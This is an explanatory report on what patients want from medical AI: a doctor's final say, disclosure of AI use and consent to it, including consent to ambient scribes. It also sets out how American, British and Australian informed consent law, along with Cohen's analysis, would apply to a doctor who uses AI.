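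Whether people notice an AI's errors may matter more now that they use chatbots. Hedrih reports that participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. People can't mark a machine down for errors they don't notice, and patients have trouble noticing errors in a fluent answer.

Patients may also lose confidence in the expertise of a doctor who disagrees with the AI. In their experiment on lung scans, Madanay and colleagues found that this may happen when radiologists recommend less testing than the AI, but may not when they recommend more.

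If patients fear uncorrected errors, they need someone who actually checks the AI's output and has the final say. They would have little reason to insist on this if they learned that doctors' corrections made results worse on average, though a vivid story about one machine error might still influence them more than the average result.

### Who is behind the software

Patients may also doubt the motives of the hospital that bought the software or the company that sells it. In *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, Nong and Platt (2025) surveyed US adults on whether they trusted their health systems to use AI responsibly and protect them from harm. They treated this as separate from whether the software works, and examined whether this trust was linked to people's knowledge of AI, their general trust and their experiences of discrimination in health care.

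Trust in the US health system is already low. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* cites a 2023 Gallup poll in which only a third of Americans had confidence in it. The article warns that trust could fall further if health systems use AI to cut costs or raise revenue at patients' expense. It gives the example of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealthcare by the families of two patients who died after it denied them coverage. The families allege that the company used an AI tool with a 90% error rate because it knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. The allegations concern insurance rather than diagnosis, but a patient who has heard of them has reason to ask whose interests a hospital's software serves.

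Some participants in the cardiovascular focus groups also wanted to know which company had made a tool, because they took the company's reputation as a sign of reliability. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted AI companies more were more likely to choose the AI clinic.

These findings link distrust of institutions to wariness about AI, but they don't show that distrust makes patients want a doctor in charge. A doctor can protect a patient from a hospital's financial motives only if she is free to act against them, and she may work for that hospital. Some patients also distrust doctors. The same article cites a study in which 60% of Americans had at most "some" trust in their physicians and hospitals. Such patients may value an outside check on the software more than approval from a doctor the hospital employs.

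In *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, Jackson (2026) proposes that health care leaders decide who is accountable before anyone uses AI on patients, and that they set checkpoints at which physicians review it.

### What better software would change

Imagine that a large, independent trial proved the software better than any radiologist at judging nodules, including in patients with scarred lungs. Each reason for wanting a doctor would fare differently:

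| What the patient wants | Would the trial settle it? | What it asks of the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that fits her case | Mostly | The final say, until there is such proof |
| To understand the decision | No, but a clear explanation might | An explanation |
| Somebody to answer for it | No | The final say, with real checking |
| Comfort and attention | No | Presence |
| Protection from machine errors | Partly | The final say, with real checking |
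| Protection from the institution's interests | Only if she trusts whoever ran the trial | Independence from the institution |

Responsibility is the hardest of these to satisfy once the software is better than the doctor. A doctor can meaningfully answer for a decision only if she can change it, but in this imagined case her changes would usually make it worse. A patient who mainly wants an accurate result would then have reason to want her to leave the software's decisions unchanged, while one who mainly wants somebody to answer for the result might accept a few more errors. The Danish respondents seemed willing to give up some extra performance to keep a physician responsible.

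Researchers rarely ask patients which of these reasons matters to them, and a survey question about the final say combines them all. The evidence is strongest for the worry about fit and the feeling of understanding, because researchers changed those directly and resistance fell. Better evidence or explanation could address both, so demand for the doctor's final say could fall as patients learn more about the software. How far it would fall depends on how many patients mainly want a doctor to take responsibility or provide comfort, which none of these experiments measured.

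In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness to engage*, men with prostate cancer whose doctors were monitoring it instead of treating it most commonly said they would consider an AI's recommendation and then consult a provider or do more research themselves. Hardly any would refuse to consider it, but none would fully accept its advice to start treatment, and only 2.8% would fully accept its advice to keep monitoring.

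## What do patients want to be told, and how do they react to it?

Patients can only ask whether a doctor checked the software's work if they know software was involved. Most Americans say they want to be told, but doctors have some reason not to tell them, because in experiments people think slightly less of a doctor who mentions using AI.

### The wish to be told

In June 2026, Yam and colleagues asked US adults how important it was for a doctor or other provider to tell them about using AI in their care. It was extremely or very important to 72%, somewhat important to 16%, and not too important or not at all important to 7%. The researchers also asked about six tasks:

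| Task for which a provider uses AI | Should tell me | No need to tell me | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People most want to be told when AI does tasks that can change their care, and they rank note-taking closer to diagnosis than to scheduling. Most adults still want to be told when AI books their appointment. Nobody asked respondents how many notices they would be willing to read, so the order of the tasks is more informative than any single percentage.

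Few people already have the information they want. Only 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said that none had and 46% weren't sure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken, since most US hospitals now use some form of AI. People with a postgraduate degree reported AI use more often than those with no education beyond high school (25% vs. 11%), but were about as likely to be unsure. Of the 16% who reported AI use, 22% said they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it, which is between 3% and 4% of all adults.

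### Has the wish grown?

Healthcare Dive said the Pew results showed that "a growing number" of Americans want doctors to disclose the use of AI. Yam and colleagues give no earlier figure for their question, so evidence of growth would have to come from other surveys.

There were two earlier national surveys. Khullar, Casalino and colleagues (2022) surveyed 926 US adults in December 2019 for *Perspectives of Patients About Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 adults in June and July 2023 for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*.

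| Survey | What respondents judged | Strongest support | Least support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, 2019 | Being told when AI played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment | 66.0% "very important" | 4.2% "not important" |
| Khullar and colleagues, 2019 | Being told when AI played a small role | 45.6% "very important" | 13.5% "not important" |
| Platt and colleagues, 2023 | "It is important that I am notified" about AI in my care | 62.7% "very true" | 4.8% "not at all true" |
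| Yam and colleagues, 2026 | A provider telling them about using AI in their care | 72% "extremely" or "very" important | 7% "not too" or "not at all" important |

The 72% in the third column adds two answers together, while each of the older figures covers only the top answer on a shorter scale, so the column does not show a rise from 66% to 72%. The size of the AI's role affects the answers even more. Among the same people in the same fortnight, the share who called it very important to be told was 20 points lower when the AI's role was small than when it was big, more than twice the largest gap between the 66.0%, the 62.7% and the 72%. Many of Platt and colleagues' respondents probably had a big role in mind, because they had just watched a video that described AI reading X-rays and suggesting treatments, according to Michigan Medicine's *People want to know if AI is used in their health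 care*.

In 2019, a majority of Americans felt strongly that they should be told when AI had a big role in their care, and a majority still do. The surveys can't show whether that majority has grown.

Platt and colleagues made a more careful comparison, with an earlier study that used the same four-point scale. People's wish to be told about the use of AI averaged 3.39, compared with 3.15 in the earlier study for the use of their health information and 3.13 for the use of their biospecimens, such as blood or tissue samples. The difference is only about a quarter of a point, and the two studies surveyed different people at different times.

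The wish to be told is not a simple measure of distrust. In the 2019 survey, 46.9% of respondents who weren't White were very concerned that AI would make a wrong diagnosis, compared with 35.9% of White respondents. But similar shares of the two groups (64.9% and 66.8%) called it very important to be told when AI plays a big role. In the Pew survey, 86% of White adults wanted a provider to tell them about AI in diagnosis, compared with 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. About half of the gap between White and Black adults arose because more Black adults said no, and about a third because more were unsure. Platt and colleagues also found a weaker wish to be told among Black respondents, and suggest that notification may be necessary but not sufficient. A notice may be less useful to someone who doubts that the hospital would act on an objection.

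### Being told, being asked and being able to refuse

A hospital can notify patients that it uses AI without asking for their consent or letting them opt out, but reports on patients' wishes often treat support for notification as support for all three.

The Pew question about control doesn't separate them either. Of the adults surveyed, 53% said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 33% thought they had at least some. 63% wanted more say, and 21% were comfortable with what they had. "More say" could mean being asked before the scan or being able to refuse the software, and a hospital would have to do quite different things to provide each.

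A November 2025 poll does distinguish permission from notice. Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports how 1,000 US adults answered a question about clinical AI. Verasight, a survey company, ran the poll, and a University of Michigan team supplied the question. The university's *AI in Healthcare* gives the team's results for two other uses of AI.

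| Use of AI | Want to give permission each time | Want notice each time, without giving permission | Want neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments or diagnosing | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Taking notes or writing visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing or scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

A small majority of the Michigan team's respondents want to give permission for the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment. More than half would do without it for notes and for billing or scheduling. Most agree that they want to be notified. The team, however, sees a strong preference for permission in all three cases.

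The phrase "each time" also narrows the choice. A patient who would gladly sign once, on registering with the hospital, had to choose between permission for every use and no permission at all. Asking once is very different in practice from asking every time, because one hospital may use AI for many tasks, and a risk score may change several times during one stay. The Michigan team concludes that an opt-out may not meet patients' expectations, but the poll didn't offer one, so some of the 54% might have been content with it.

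In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, 384 of 518 participants (74.1%) thought consent was necessary before AI interprets a mammogram. That is 20 percentage points above Verasight's figure for clinical AI in general, but the question covered only mammograms, and requiring consent for one mammogram is a much smaller demand than requiring permission for every clinical use of AI.

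The cardiovascular focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* help explain why some patients would accept being told about AI without being asked for consent. One participant felt unqualified to decide whether the care team should use AI and would leave the decision to the team, but still wanted to know about it. The participants had all agreed to spend two days writing about AI in an online discussion, but they disagreed about what a hospital should ask them. Others wanted to consent every time, or once for everything, or only before anyone shared their data outside the care team. One saw no reason to treat AI differently from any other computer system a doctor uses.

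### Consent to a scribe

Patients are most likely to be asked in person about ambient scribes, of all the uses of AI, because the software records what they say. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic, 54 of whom answered the questions about scribes.

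Of these 54 patients, 28 wanted to be told about a scribe in their consultation, 13 didn't mind, and 13 preferred not to be told. Yet 36 wanted the clinic to ask for their consent at every visit or every use, so at least eight wanted to be asked for consent even though they hadn't said they wanted to be told. The most likely explanation is that none of the four reported answers about consent (every time, every visit, once for all future visits, and no AI at all) let patients say that consent was unnecessary.

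Twelve patients chose the last of those answers, no AI at all. They included 8 of the 21 patients aged 60 or over, 4 of the 18 under 45, and none of the 15 aged 45 to 59. This pattern by age may not hold elsewhere, because the groups were small and the patients volunteered in a waiting room. But a clinic that told these 12 patients it used AI and offered no alternative would give them very little of what they wanted.

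In practice very few patients refuse an AI scribe. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients in California refused one when staff used a standard form of notice, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. Many patients probably don't mind, particularly if a scribe has been used at an earlier visit and nothing bad happened. But patients notified by a sign aren't asked whether they agree, and they can't refuse if they haven't read it. Even a patient who has read it would have to object in front of the doctor whose help they came for.

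How often patients refuse also depends on how doctors handle the subject. According to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, physicians avoided introducing the scribe in some encounters, and those encounters can't add to a count of refusals. Some patients ask the doctor to switch the scribe off partway through, or hesitate when the conversation turns to mental or sexual health. A patient who agreed at the start may not have expected to discuss these topics, so asking only then can miss a later change of mind.

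Refusing AI may also mean waiting, which these surveys on scribes and permission did not ask about. The mammogram survey did, and 57.1% of patients were willing to wait several hours to a few days for a radiologist's review, while 19.5% wanted immediate results from the AI. Patients might have answered differently if the wait had been weeks.

### What patients want to know

A notice saying only "we use AI" would answer few of the questions that the 42 people in the cardiovascular focus groups raised. They wanted to know what the tool was for and how much it would influence the doctor's decision. Several asked how accurate it was, what its limits were, and how its results compared with ordinary care. They also asked what it would cost them and whether anyone would share or sell their data.

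The participants mostly wanted to hear this from their own doctor or another member of the care team. They wanted to hear it before or during use for riskier tools, but for others a line in the after-visit summary could be enough. Of the 42 participants, 33 liked the idea of labels for AI tools, but some doubted that a label would help. One pointed out that people already struggle to understand everything on a nutrition label.

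Participants agreed less on how much patients should be told. Of the 42, 28 thought it important to be informed of every use of AI, while the other 14 were neutral or thought it unimportant. Some wanted to see everything the AI found. Others wanted to see only what was serious enough to treat, because a list of minor findings could frighten people needlessly. The group was also unusually well educated, with 34 holding at least a bachelor's degree. Patients who find medical information harder to read might want less detail, or want someone to go through it with them.

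National figures also suggest that people want an explanation from a person. In a survey by Khullar and colleagues, 71.5% of people said they would be uncomfortable with a diagnosis from a program that was right 90% of the time but couldn't explain its results, and 58.0% would still be uncomfortable if it were right 98% of the time. More people were very uncomfortable with AI telling them they had cancer (57.6%) than with AI diagnosing it (42.8%).

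Patients who want to know something would not necessarily act on it. Park (2024), in *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI*, came closer to testing this than the interviews by Robertson and colleagues, in which most patients said they would want to know, because it tied the information to a decision. In Park's experiment, 1,000 people in South Korea rated how important information about an AI tool used in diagnosis would be in deciding whether to receive treatment. They gave such information more importance when the doctor had used an AI tool. These ratings still rely on people's own judgement of what would influence them rather than on observed decisions.

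Doctors may not have the answers patients want most. In the fracture clinic, patients could tick anything that would make them more comfortable with a scribe. The most common choice was assurances about data protection, ticked by 23 of the 55, followed by a chance to review the notes (17) and an explanation by clinic staff (16). Only 10 ticked a clear consent process. Yet in the primary care study, many physicians struggled with questions about where the recordings go, who has access to them and what would happen after a breach. A patient can therefore discuss the recording with a physician, agree to it and still know very little about what happens to it.

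### What disclosure costs the doctor

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, measured how people judge a doctor who mentions AI. In January 2025, they showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor, of the kind found on billboards or social media. One randomly chosen group saw an advertisement that didn't mention AI. The other three groups saw almost the same advertisement, with a statement that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Everyone then rated the doctor from 1 to 5:

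| AI in the advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| For administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| For diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| For treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every rating in the three lower rows is significantly below the corresponding rating in the top row. The lower ratings for administrative AI are surprising, because software that handles paperwork has no obvious bearing on a doctor's empathy. A doctor who mentions using it may lose some goodwill over something many patients don't need to hear about. The evidence is weakest for competence, where the difference for administrative AI only just reached significance (P = 0.04).

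The losses Reis and colleagues report are small. Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, ranged from 0.16 for competence with administrative AI to 0.41 for willingness to see a doctor who used AI for treatment. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.41 means there is about a 61% chance that a random person who saw no mention of AI would be more willing to make an appointment than a random person who read about AI for treatment. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%. Even the lowest average in the table is above 3, the midpoint of the scale.

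The same researchers had earlier tested whether a doctor's supervision prevents this reaction to AI advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants read short written exchanges about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but the label attributed them to a physician, an AI, or both. The joint label was accurate, because ChatGPT had helped to write the answers and a physician had edited them.

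Labelling advice as the joint work of a physician and AI did not improve its ratings over advice labelled as AI alone. In the first experiment, 1,050 people rated advice labelled as AI alone 0.27 standard deviations lower for empathy than advice labelled as a physician's, and advice labelled as joint work 0.26 lower. For reliability, the differences were 0.28 and 0.29. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 1,230 people in the United Kingdom, who were also less willing to follow the advice under either AI label. They found it equally easy to understand under all three labels.

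This seems to conflict with Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge's finding that resistance disappeared when AI only supported a doctor's decision, but the doctor's role may explain the difference. In the British experiment, the joint label described a chatbot whose answers a doctor revised and supplemented. The researchers mention another study in which people trusted the combination of human and AI significantly more once they were assured that humans would remain the decision-makers. Patients may therefore care whether the doctor makes the decision or only corrects a draft, and they can't tell which from a notice that a doctor "reviews" the AI's output.

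The lower ratings didn't make people less interested in the tool itself. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. They didn't know the link was fictitious. Of those who read answers labelled as a physician's, 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for the two together, and chance could easily explain these differences. People may save a link out of curiosity, so this is weak evidence that they would take the advice.

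### Wanting to know and minding the answer

Patients can want a doctor to disclose the use of AI and also think less of the doctor for using it, without contradicting themselves. Similarly, a house buyer wants the seller to mention damp, but offers less after hearing about it. Patients would have less reason to want disclosure if AI use didn't affect their opinion of the doctor.

The averages may also combine people who react very differently. If one person in five rated the doctor a full point less trustworthy and the other four didn't change their ratings, the average would fall by 0.2 points, roughly the drop for administrative AI. Most patients could want to be told about AI use without trusting the doctor less because of it. The published averages don't show how many people reacted strongly.

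Readers of the advertisement that didn't mention AI may have assumed the doctor didn't use it. Since most American physicians now use AI for something, that assumption would often be wrong, and the silent doctor would benefit from a false impression. Reis and colleagues didn't test what happens when a patient discovers the AI later. That could well reduce trust more than telling the patient at the start, and a doctor deciding whether to tell patients would need to know the size of both losses. Whether doctors ought to tell patients regardless of the consequences for themselves is a separate, ethical question.

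### An advertisement and a conversation

An advertisement is a poor stand-in for a consultation. The doctor in the advertisement is a stranger who has chosen to present AI as a selling point, and the reader can't ask why. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may worry about losing control of their data, and about doctors relying too much on AI, spending less time with patients or charging more. In a consultation, the doctor could respond to each of these worries.

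Most participants in the cardiovascular focus groups said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and some said they would think better of a doctor who kept up with new technology. They were talking about doctors they knew, and one said the relationship rested on years of personal contact. But 26 of the 42 participants were familiar or very familiar with AI, and they were predicting their own reactions. The people who saw the advertisements didn't know that others had seen a different version, so their ratings are better evidence of reactions that people might not admit to or notice in themselves.

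In a University of Würzburg statement, Reis and colleagues advise doctors who mention AI to address patients' concerns and point out the benefits, such as more time for personal care. The advice is sensible, but their experiment didn't compare mentioning AI alone with mentioning it and explaining it. In the fracture clinic, 26 of the 52 patients who answered agreed that a scribe could help the doctor focus on them, so about half might find that benefit believable. Of 54 patients, 19 said a recommendation from the doctor would make them more likely to consent to a scribe, 6 said it would make them less likely, and 29 said it would make no difference.

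Patients may also hold back in a conversation, which is not a risk with an advertisement. Of the 54 patients, 16 said they would be less open about their concerns with a scribe listening. If they were, their doctor could hear less about what is wrong with them, even if they still trusted the doctor.

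## What does informed consent law require when an algorithm contributes to care?

Most Americans want doctors to tell them about AI, but a doctor who says nothing has not necessarily broken the law. Judges developed informed consent law in cases where doctors hadn't disclosed the risks of an operation or an alternative treatment. Software that helps a doctor think is neither of these, so this court-made law, unlike some newer statutes on AI, probably doesn't require doctors to mention it in most cases. A patient has a better argument when nobody checked the software's output, but she may still lose if she can't show that knowing about it would have changed anything.

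### What a patient has to prove

The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) became the classic American statement of a doctor's duty to disclose. In 1959 Dr. Spence operated on the spine of a young FBI clerk-typist with back pain, without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation." The day after surgery the patient fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that mentioning the risk might deter patients from surgery they needed. The trial judge ended the case without letting the jury decide it, but the federal appeals court ordered a new trial.

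Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the four things a patient must usually prove. Suppose the patient with the nodule has part of her lung removed and now lives with constant pain, a risk her surgeon never mentioned. She has to show that:

- the surgeon failed to disclose a risk that the law required him to disclose
- the risk materialised and harmed her
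- she, or a prudent person in her position, would have decided differently after hearing about it
- no exception, such as an emergency, excused the surgeon's silence.

The third point is causation, for which the D.C. Circuit deliberately set a strict test. The court asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. A badly injured patient will often sincerely believe that she would have refused the operation, but this is a guess, and the injury may have influenced it. Her testimony therefore counts as evidence but doesn't settle the matter. If a prudent person would have gone ahead anyway, the patient gets no damages, even if the surgeon was wrong to stay silent. The same court again stressed the patient's burden of proving causation in *David E. Henderson, Appellant, v. Louis Milobsky* (1978).

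The exceptions to disclosure are narrow. A doctor can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without discussing the risks, and can withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. But a doctor can't withhold a risk out of fear that the patient will refuse a treatment she needs, which was Spence's reason for not disclosing it. Under *Canterbury*, the doctor has to produce the evidence for an exception.

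All of this assumes that the patient is deciding about a treatment. The D.C. Circuit named three main topics for disclosure: the treatment's dangers, the alternatives to it, and what is likely to happen without it. Using software to read a scan doesn't obviously fall under any of them. According to Cohen, some American states limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states, a patient complaining about how a scan was read would probably have no consent claim.

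### Who decides what a patient should hear

American states are split roughly evenly between two standards of disclosure. Under the professional standard, doctors must disclose what responsible doctors customarily disclose. Cohen's example is *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), in which the Kansas Supreme Court required the disclosures that a reasonable practitioner would make in similar circumstances.

The D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors shared a custom about what to tell patients, and it feared that expert witnesses would present their own opinions as one. Its more fundamental objection to this standard was that it let the profession decide how far a patient could exercise her right to choose. The court instead adopted the reasonable-patient standard, under which a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to forgo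 the treatment. Jurors can judge this without a medical expert. Doctors don't have to list every remote risk, or dangers that the average person already knows about, such as infection after surgery. But even a very small chance of death or serious disability may be material.

The High Court of Australia went further in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). The patient, already blind in one eye, had asked anxiously about the risks but was not told of the risk of blindness in the other. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would probably care about it, even if a typical patient would not.

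The UK Supreme Court adopted both parts of the Australian test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her doctor didn't warn her about the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her son was born with serious disabilities. The court's press summary, *Montgomery (Appellant) v Lanarkshire Health Board (Respondent)* (2015), puts the risk at 9–10% for women with diabetes. The court distinguished between working out what the risks are, which takes medical skill, and deciding whether to discuss them, which concerns the patient's rights. It left the second question to the courts. Doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and any reasonable alternative treatments.

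In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered who decides which alternative treatments are reasonable. Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist didn't offer him anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that a court should decide whether the drugs were a reasonable alternative. The court disagreed. It held that a doctor may leave out an option she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, even if other responsible doctors would have offered it. She must tell the patient about all the reasonable options that remain, including no treatment where that is reasonable.

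British law therefore uses the reasonable-patient standard for risks and something close to the professional standard for alternatives. If a hospital uses AI to read a scan, the patient might argue that she should have been told a radiologist could read it without AI. She would first have to persuade a court that a way of reading a scan counts as a treatment. The hospital could then argue that a reading without AI was not a reasonable alternative, and she would lose if responsible radiologists agreed.

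### Cohen's argument, premise by premise

Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, starts from a man with prostate cancer. His doctor recommends surgery over monitoring the tumour and explains the risks of surgery at length. She doesn't tell him that her recommendation came from an AI that had analysed his age, the size of his tumour and other details in his record. Cohen argues that she has probably not broken the law:

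1. A doctor's recommendation draws on many inputs, such as vague memories of lectures, journal articles, the habits of colleagues and the results of her last 30 patients.
2. Consent law doesn't require her to list these inputs, and most patients would find it odd if she did.
3. The output of an AI is another input of this kind.
4. Consent law therefore doesn't usually require her to disclose it.

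He reaches this conclusion under both standards. The professional standard is harder to apply, because doctors can't have a settled custom about a technology they have only just started using. Cohen looks to similar situations instead, and his impression is that few doctors mention the simpler computer aids they already consult. Under the reasonable-patient standard, he finds it implausible that a court would treat one input among many as material.

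The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third. Whether it is true depends on why doctors needn't list their inputs. One possible reason is that the law covers treatments and their risks, not the doctor's reasoning. In that case, AI falls outside the duty to disclose, however strongly patients feel about it. Another possible reason is that patients already assume their doctor went to lectures and reads journals, so telling them would add nothing, just as doctors needn't mention dangers everyone knows about. If that is the reason, AI is different for now, because nearly half of Americans don't know whether a provider has ever used it in their care. The difference would shrink as patients came to expect its use.

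Cohen notes a circularity, since how much patients care about the use of AI depends partly on how common they think it is, which depends partly on whether the law makes doctors disclose it.

Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) rejects the comparison between AI and a journal article. It argues that patients should know how and why doctors arrive at recommendations, including whether a doctor collaborated with an AI, and that patients may also be supplying the AI with data or taking part in research. The distinction has some merit, because a journal article contains the same findings whichever patient the doctor is treating, while the software gives a conclusion about this one. But a colleague also gives a conclusion about a particular patient. Cohen imagines a young doctor who phones a senior mentor, accepts a diagnosis he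 can't quite follow and presents it to the patient without mentioning the call. Cohen isn't sure that this wrongs the patient. If it doesn't, anyone arguing that doctors must disclose their use of AI has to explain how AI differs from the mentor as well as from the article.

A more promising reply concerns patients for whom the software works less well. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, argues that medical AI probably encodes centuries of unequal care, and that the consent process for people of colour should change to reflect this. That would be a reform, but part of the concern fits existing law. Cohen gives the example of a system that recommends treatment based on mammograms and was trained on too few African-American women. A doctor who knows about such a weakness knows of a specific risk to a specific patient, which is much closer to what the courts have required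 doctors to disclose than the bare fact that AI was involved. The same goes for the patient with scarred lungs, if her radiologist knows that the software often misses nodules in lungs like hers and relies on it anyway. But doctors often don't know which patients a tool works badly for, and under *Canterbury* courts judge them by what they could foresee at the time.

Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, examine the uncertainties that AI creates under existing American law and suggest an approach based on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together.

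All these positions rely on analogy. In July 2024, Verdict wrote that the legal system had not yet tested whether patients must be told about AI and consent to it.

### When silence is riskier

Cohen doesn't think doctors can always stay silent. The clearest exception is when a patient asks whether the doctor relied on an AI and the doctor answers falsely. A few courts have held doctors liable under consent law for misrepresenting their credentials to patients who asked. At least one court rejected a consent claim of this kind but suggested that the patient might sue for fraud.

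Another exception applies when the doctor has no good reason to believe that the software works. Cohen compares this with choosing a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any reasonable patient would want to know. However, he doesn't think software falls under this exception just because nobody can explain how it reaches its conclusions. Doctors have long prescribed aspirin without telling patients that they don't know how it works. They need good evidence that a treatment or tool works, which for software could come from a clinical trial or a regulator's review.

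The software's purpose may also matter. In *Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), a doctor removed a patient's spleen without telling him that he planned to develop a cell line from it. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests, unrelated to the patient's health, that may affect their judgement. An AI that a hospital uses to improve diagnosis doesn't create such a conflict, but one that steers doctors towards cheaper and slightly worse treatments comes much closer. However, Cohen notes that courts have only occasionally accepted similar claims about financial pressure on doctors.

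Cohen's remaining exception covers AI that makes, or nearly makes, the decision. A doctor who follows every recommendation automatically is no longer treating the software as one input among many, so the third premise fails. Cohen supports the exception with cases about patients who got a different surgeon from the one they expected.

### Substitute surgeons and inexperienced ones

In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a man agreed to have Dr. Pirozzi remove his kidney stones. Pirozzi was off duty on the day of the surgery, and two colleagues operated. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the patient could sue the colleagues for battery, meaning unauthorised physical contact, and Pirozzi for breaching his duty to the patient. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a surgeon to get consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation and thereby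 exposing the patient to a greater risk of injury.

Most of the facts that helped these patients are missing when the case involves an AI instead of a substitute surgeon. Perna had asked for a particular doctor, but the nodule patient has probably never met her radiologist and may not know the radiologist's name. Hurley's case depended on an increased risk, whereas a hospital will usually say that it bought the software to reduce errors. Both cases also involved surgery. Battery claims are attractive to patients because even a harmless unauthorised operation can bring nominal damages, as a Pennsylvania court noted in *Grabowski v. Quigley* (1996), but software that analyses an existing image doesn't touch the patient.

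Cohen tests the comparison on a diagnosis instead of an operation, imagining a patient who goes to a renowned diagnostician whose junior colleague secretly makes the diagnosis. Cohen thinks a consent claim might succeed in a state that doesn't limit the informed consent duty to surgery. The example supports disclosure when software replaces a doctor whom the patient has reason to expect, but much less so when that doctor does the work with the software's help.

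The cases on doctors' experience are weaker still. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient became quadriplegic after surgery on an aneurysm, a bulging blood vessel, in her brain. Her surgeon had said that he had done comparable operations "dozens" of times, but those operations were on aneurysms that were easier to treat. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable patient would have considered his inexperience material. By analogy, a family doctor who can judge a nodule only with the software's help might have to tell the patient so. But most courts that have considered the issue hold that doctors needn't disclose their experience, because only information about the procedure itself is material.

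Two less famous cases may be better guides to newly installed software. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a Connecticut court held that a reasonable patient would want to know that her dentist was using unfamiliar equipment in an office that wasn't ready for business. In *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), a hospital moved a badly injured child using a ventilator that was there for a sales demonstration. The ventilator failed, and the child died shortly afterwards. The Utah Court of Appeals said that a hospital should have its own duty to obtain consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. Cohen calls this case unusual, and few courts seem to have built on it. But its reasoning fits a hospital that starts using an AI before testing it on its own patients, since the hospital often knows more about the software than the doctor does. The reasoning would apply less as staff gained experience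 with the tool.

### The four versions of the scan

The table shows how these older cases would apply to the patient with the nodule if nobody told her about the AI and she didn't ask.

| What happened | Duty to mention the AI under the professional standard | Duty to mention the AI under the reasonable-patient standard |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reviewed the software's flag | Only if radiologists customarily mention it | Probably none |
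| Nobody reviewed the software's result | Unclear, because a custom may not exist yet | Arguable, and the strongest of the four |
| Software recommended surgery and the doctor agreed | Only if doctors customarily mention it | Probably none, if the doctor explained the options |
| An ambient scribe drafted the note | Only if doctors customarily mention it | Very unlikely |

The reviewed scan is the easiest case for the hospital. The radiologist looked at the image and formed her own view, so the software's flag fits Cohen's description of an input. If she and the software both missed a cancer, the patient would naturally claim ordinary negligence, on the ground that the radiologist read the scan carelessly. The patient can bring that claim whether or not anyone told her about the software.

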